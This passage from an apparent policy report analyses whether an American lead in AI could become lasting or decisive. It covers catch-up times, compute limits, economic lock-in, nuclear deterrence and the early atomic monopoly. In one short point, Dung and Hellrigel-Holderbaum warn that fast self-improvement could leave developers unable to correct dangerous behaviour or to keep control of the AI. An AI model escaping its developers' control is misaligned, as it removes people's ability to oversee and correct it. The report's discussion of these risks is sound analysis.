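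The time needed to catch a halted leader changes a great deal with the follower's sources of progress. Gan reports the first, second, fifth and last figures below, and the other two come from putting different values into the paper's formula:

| Follower's sources of progress | Months to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|
| Baseline: much copying and slow research of its own | 12.0 |
| Half as much copying, the same research | 14.9 |
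| No copying, the same research | about 20 |
| No copying, a ninth of the leader's compute | about 11 |
| No copying, research fast enough to have kept pace | 6.0 |
| No copying, the same compute as the leader | 4.4 |

Cutting off an imitator gains the leader a lot of time, but a follower that does its own research can close the gap quickly once the leader stops. The baseline follower is an extreme imitator, with research only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. China has about 11% of American compute by Parrack's estimate, so it probably depends less on copying than this follower does, and better American security would gain less time than in the baseline.

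Copying alone can't put the follower ahead, because there is nothing left to copy once it has caught up. In Gan's baseline, if both sides' compute grew equally fast, the leader could cut the share it uses for research from 50% to just under 1% and never be overtaken. This result depends on the follower's own research being very slow, and a follower with stronger research would overtake a leader that cut back this far.

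### When the same gap in months means more

Even if the lag stays constant in months, the gap in what each side can do can grow. At full speed, Gan's leader takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1 on the capability scale. It reaches the halfway point after about 15 months and covers the second half in the last three.

On that path, a six-month lag equals about 6% of the scale at the start, 20% a year later, and 71% when the leader finishes. The follower's AI would then be as good as the leader's had been six months earlier, but most of the progress would have happened in those six months.

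The calculation depends on Gan's assumption that research at the top of the scale is ten times as productive as at the bottom. Each point on such a scale also may not add the same amount of power. But if progress did accelerate like this, today's lag of several months would be poor evidence that the leader's advantage was small.

### What could slow the acceleration

New ideas in a field tend to get harder to find over time. Whether progress accelerates once AI research is fully automated depends on whether the automated workforce grows fast enough to make up for this. Economists describe this balance with a number called r, the returns to research effort. Progress slows if r is below 1, continues at the same rate if r is exactly 1, and accelerates if r is above 1.

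Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, based on historical data from three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months. They warn that the data are limited, and r could fall as the easier ideas run out.

Experiments are a more immediate problem. An automated researcher can have an idea in seconds, but testing it may require thousands of chips. The AI Futures Project modelled a workforce 1,000 times as large as today's, with every member as good as the best human AI researchers. With the same compute, progress was only 25 times as fast. Even that would fit a year's progress into about two weeks, so the bottleneck would limit an explosion but not prevent it. The bottleneck would be tighter if experiments have to grow along with the largest models, and Chan and colleagues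 find mixed evidence on whether they do.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that compute can run short in several ways. A laboratory needs it to run automated researchers, test their ideas and train the resulting models, and a shortage for any one of these can hold back progress if having plenty for the others can't make up for it. Training the largest models can take three months or more, which limits how quickly one generation can follow another unless developers find ways to improve existing models instead. The supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's rate of progress. Models can learn from their own checked attempts in mathematics and programming, but in a field like biology they may have to wait for laboratory results.

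Tom Davidson, who also works at Forethought, applies METR's findings to these limits in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He explains that better AI has supplied much more research labour than he expected, roughly doubling the speed of progress without running into a shortage of compute. He sees this as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research soon. But he has become only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow, because a shortage could still appear later.

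These limits would affect the leader and the follower differently. If good ideas become harder to find, the follower benefits because it can copy ideas that the leader had to work to discover. But if experiments are the bottleneck, the leader benefits from having more chips to run them on. An American lead could therefore grow even without an explosion.

Timing also matters because of hardware. A better model can help with research immediately, but building a factory to make a better chip may take years. The AI Futures Project expects China to be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion comes in the 2030s, because it could have many more chips of its own by then. The group thinks America's lead could shrink to almost nothing by 2030 if export controls are weak, but could last until 2035 or later if they are strict. On this view, whoever has the most compute when recursive self-improvement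 begins gains the most from it, so even a temporary compute lead might have permanent effects.

### Could a lead lock in without an explosion?

In the RAND study *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) argues that a lead could also become permanent through ordinary economic growth. The study models two economies that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. In the model, using AI generates experience that improves it, and the extra income pays for more hardware. If these effects are strong enough, even a lead of a few months keeps growing.

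Sytsma tests thousands of combinations of assumptions. In some, imitation closes the gap, and in others the gap grows into extreme dominance. One illustrative case leads to dominance even though AI does not improve itself and is no more productive than people. A follower has a much better chance of escaping dominance if it acts while the gap is still small. It can delay or prevent a lead that grows through investment, but an intelligence explosion is much harder to stop once it has begun.

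Radio eventually broke a similar loop in Britain's cable business. Sytsma's model leaves out that possibility because both economies in it use the same kind of technology.

Imitation is also slow in the model. At the fastest rate Sytsma considers, closing half of a technology gap takes more than two years if nothing else changes. It would take about seven months if the follower absorbed 10% of the remaining gap each month. The flywheel effects have no historical data behind them, and two of the most important are set near the top of their assumed range in the case that leads to dominance without self-improvement. So the study is good evidence that lock-in is possible without an explosion, but it can't show how likely that is.

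### From better AI to power over other states

A large compute lead would be useful even if both countries had equally good AI. Parrack calculates that if China put half its compute into research, an American laboratory could match that research with a small part of American chips. The United States would then have about 17 times as much compute as China for everything else, and could run several AI defenders for every AI attacker China had. But Parrack warns that the lead in AI itself is an illusion if China can steal American models, and wants American laboratories to slow down and use the time to improve security.

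In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be enough to give a country a decisive strategic advantage. AGI means AI at least as good as the most capable people at every kind of mental work. If AI develops in many small steps, a country one step ahead may have only a small military advantage. For a decisive one, it might need to reach step 30 while its rival was still at step 15. Meanwhile, rivals would be trying to steal its models or sabotage its data centres.

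They also argue that an intelligence explosion might not help the country that started it. The faster AI improves, the less time its developers have to notice and correct dangerous behaviour. If the developers lost control of the AI, no government would have the advantage. This is a strong reason not to race, but it would not reassure the follower, which could lose control of its future too.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't rule out a decisive advantage. They accept that AI might help laboratories prevent theft, and that better algorithms might let a leader pull away quickly. They conclude only that winning the race is worth less than supporters of racing think.

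### Would nuclear deterrence still work?

In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon makes the strongest case that nuclear deterrence would survive one state's lead in AI. To escape nuclear retaliation, the leading state would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or stop all those that survived. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to make either possible.

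A surprise attack would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at the same time. If it had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, the probability of destroying them all would be only 37%. The attacker could never rehearse the whole operation, and the defender could make it harder with decoys. A rival could also try to evade missile defences by using missiles that change course unpredictably, or by smuggling bombs into the leader's cities before a war.

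North Korea shows how little it takes to deter a much stronger state. Its population is 7% of America's and its economy is tiny, but the United States can't safely invade it. Despite its superior wealth and weapons, the United States also hasn't persuaded North Korea to give up its nuclear programme.

AI could weaken deterrence without abolishing it, however. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how valuable the prize must be before a surprise attack seems worthwhile:

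prize needed = (cost of attacking + (1 − p) × damage from retaliation) / p

Here p is the chance that the attack prevents retaliation. If the attacker loses 1 unit by attacking and another 100 if its rival retaliates, the prize has to be worth 102 when p is 50%, 12 when it is 90% and only 2 when it is 99%. A leader that trusted its AI's estimate of p might therefore take a risk that no government has taken so far. The paper goes further and assumes that a country with AGI would dominate its rivals so completely that they could not retaliate, an assumption that Fearon disputes.

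Whether AI makes a lead grow depends largely on how quickly each side can change its forces. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that the first American Columbia-class submarine will take 11 years to build, and that even modest changes to warheads usually take a decade. If AI found a new way to track submarines, a rival might not be able to replace its fleet in time. But the leader would also need time to build the new sensors and weapons, train people to use them and reorganise its forces. Fearon thinks the greatest military benefits may go to whichever state uses AI to improve its arms industry, a task that depends as much on politics and organisation as on intelligence.

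Some of the rival's countermeasures, such as adding decoys or keeping bombers in the air, would be quicker than building a new submarine. Nuclear deterrence would probably survive a lead of several months and perhaps one of several years. That judgment is much less certain for AI vastly more capable than any person. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares people who speculate about such an AI's powers to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The paper adds that fear of a surprise attack could make a nuclear power dangerously quick to fire in a crisis, even if the attack would have failed.

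Deterrence also protects a country only from threats serious enough to make nuclear retaliation believable. No government would use nuclear weapons just because a rival had better medicines, cheaper factories or more effective spies. Fearon himself expects that the first country to use AI well in battle might be able to seize minor territories. A leading country could therefore gain a strategic monopoly without a decisive strategic advantage over the nuclear powers.

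### The American atomic monopoly

The United States had a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world, the atomic bomb, for just over four years, from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union's in August 1949. That was well short of the decade that would have made the monopoly durable.

Spies helped end the American nuclear monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American bomb project, gave the Soviet Union details of the design, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy. But the historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought Soviet scientists and factories could have produced a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without such help, so spying shortened the monopoly by only a few years. The CIA had thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, so the United States also overestimated how long its lead would last.

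The nuclear monopoly gave the United States less control over its main rival than one might expect. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948. The United States then had only about 50 bombs, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe while American bombers were attacking Soviet cities. A few people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted to threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control, but the American government never tried to preserve its monopoly by force.

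AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* argues that the atomic bomb gave the United States unparalleled influence but then led to an arms race that nearly destroyed the country. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and one in two.

The comparison with the early American nuclear monopoly could understate what an AI leader might do, because AI may be able to improve itself, which atomic bombs could not do. The Soviet Union needed only a small number of working weapons to make an American attack very dangerous. A country trying to catch up with a self-improving AI might get little protection from matching what the leader had three years earlier, because the leader would be advancing faster and faster. But in 1945 the United States' main rival had no nuclear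 weapons with which to retaliate, an advantage no AI leader would have over China or Russia today.
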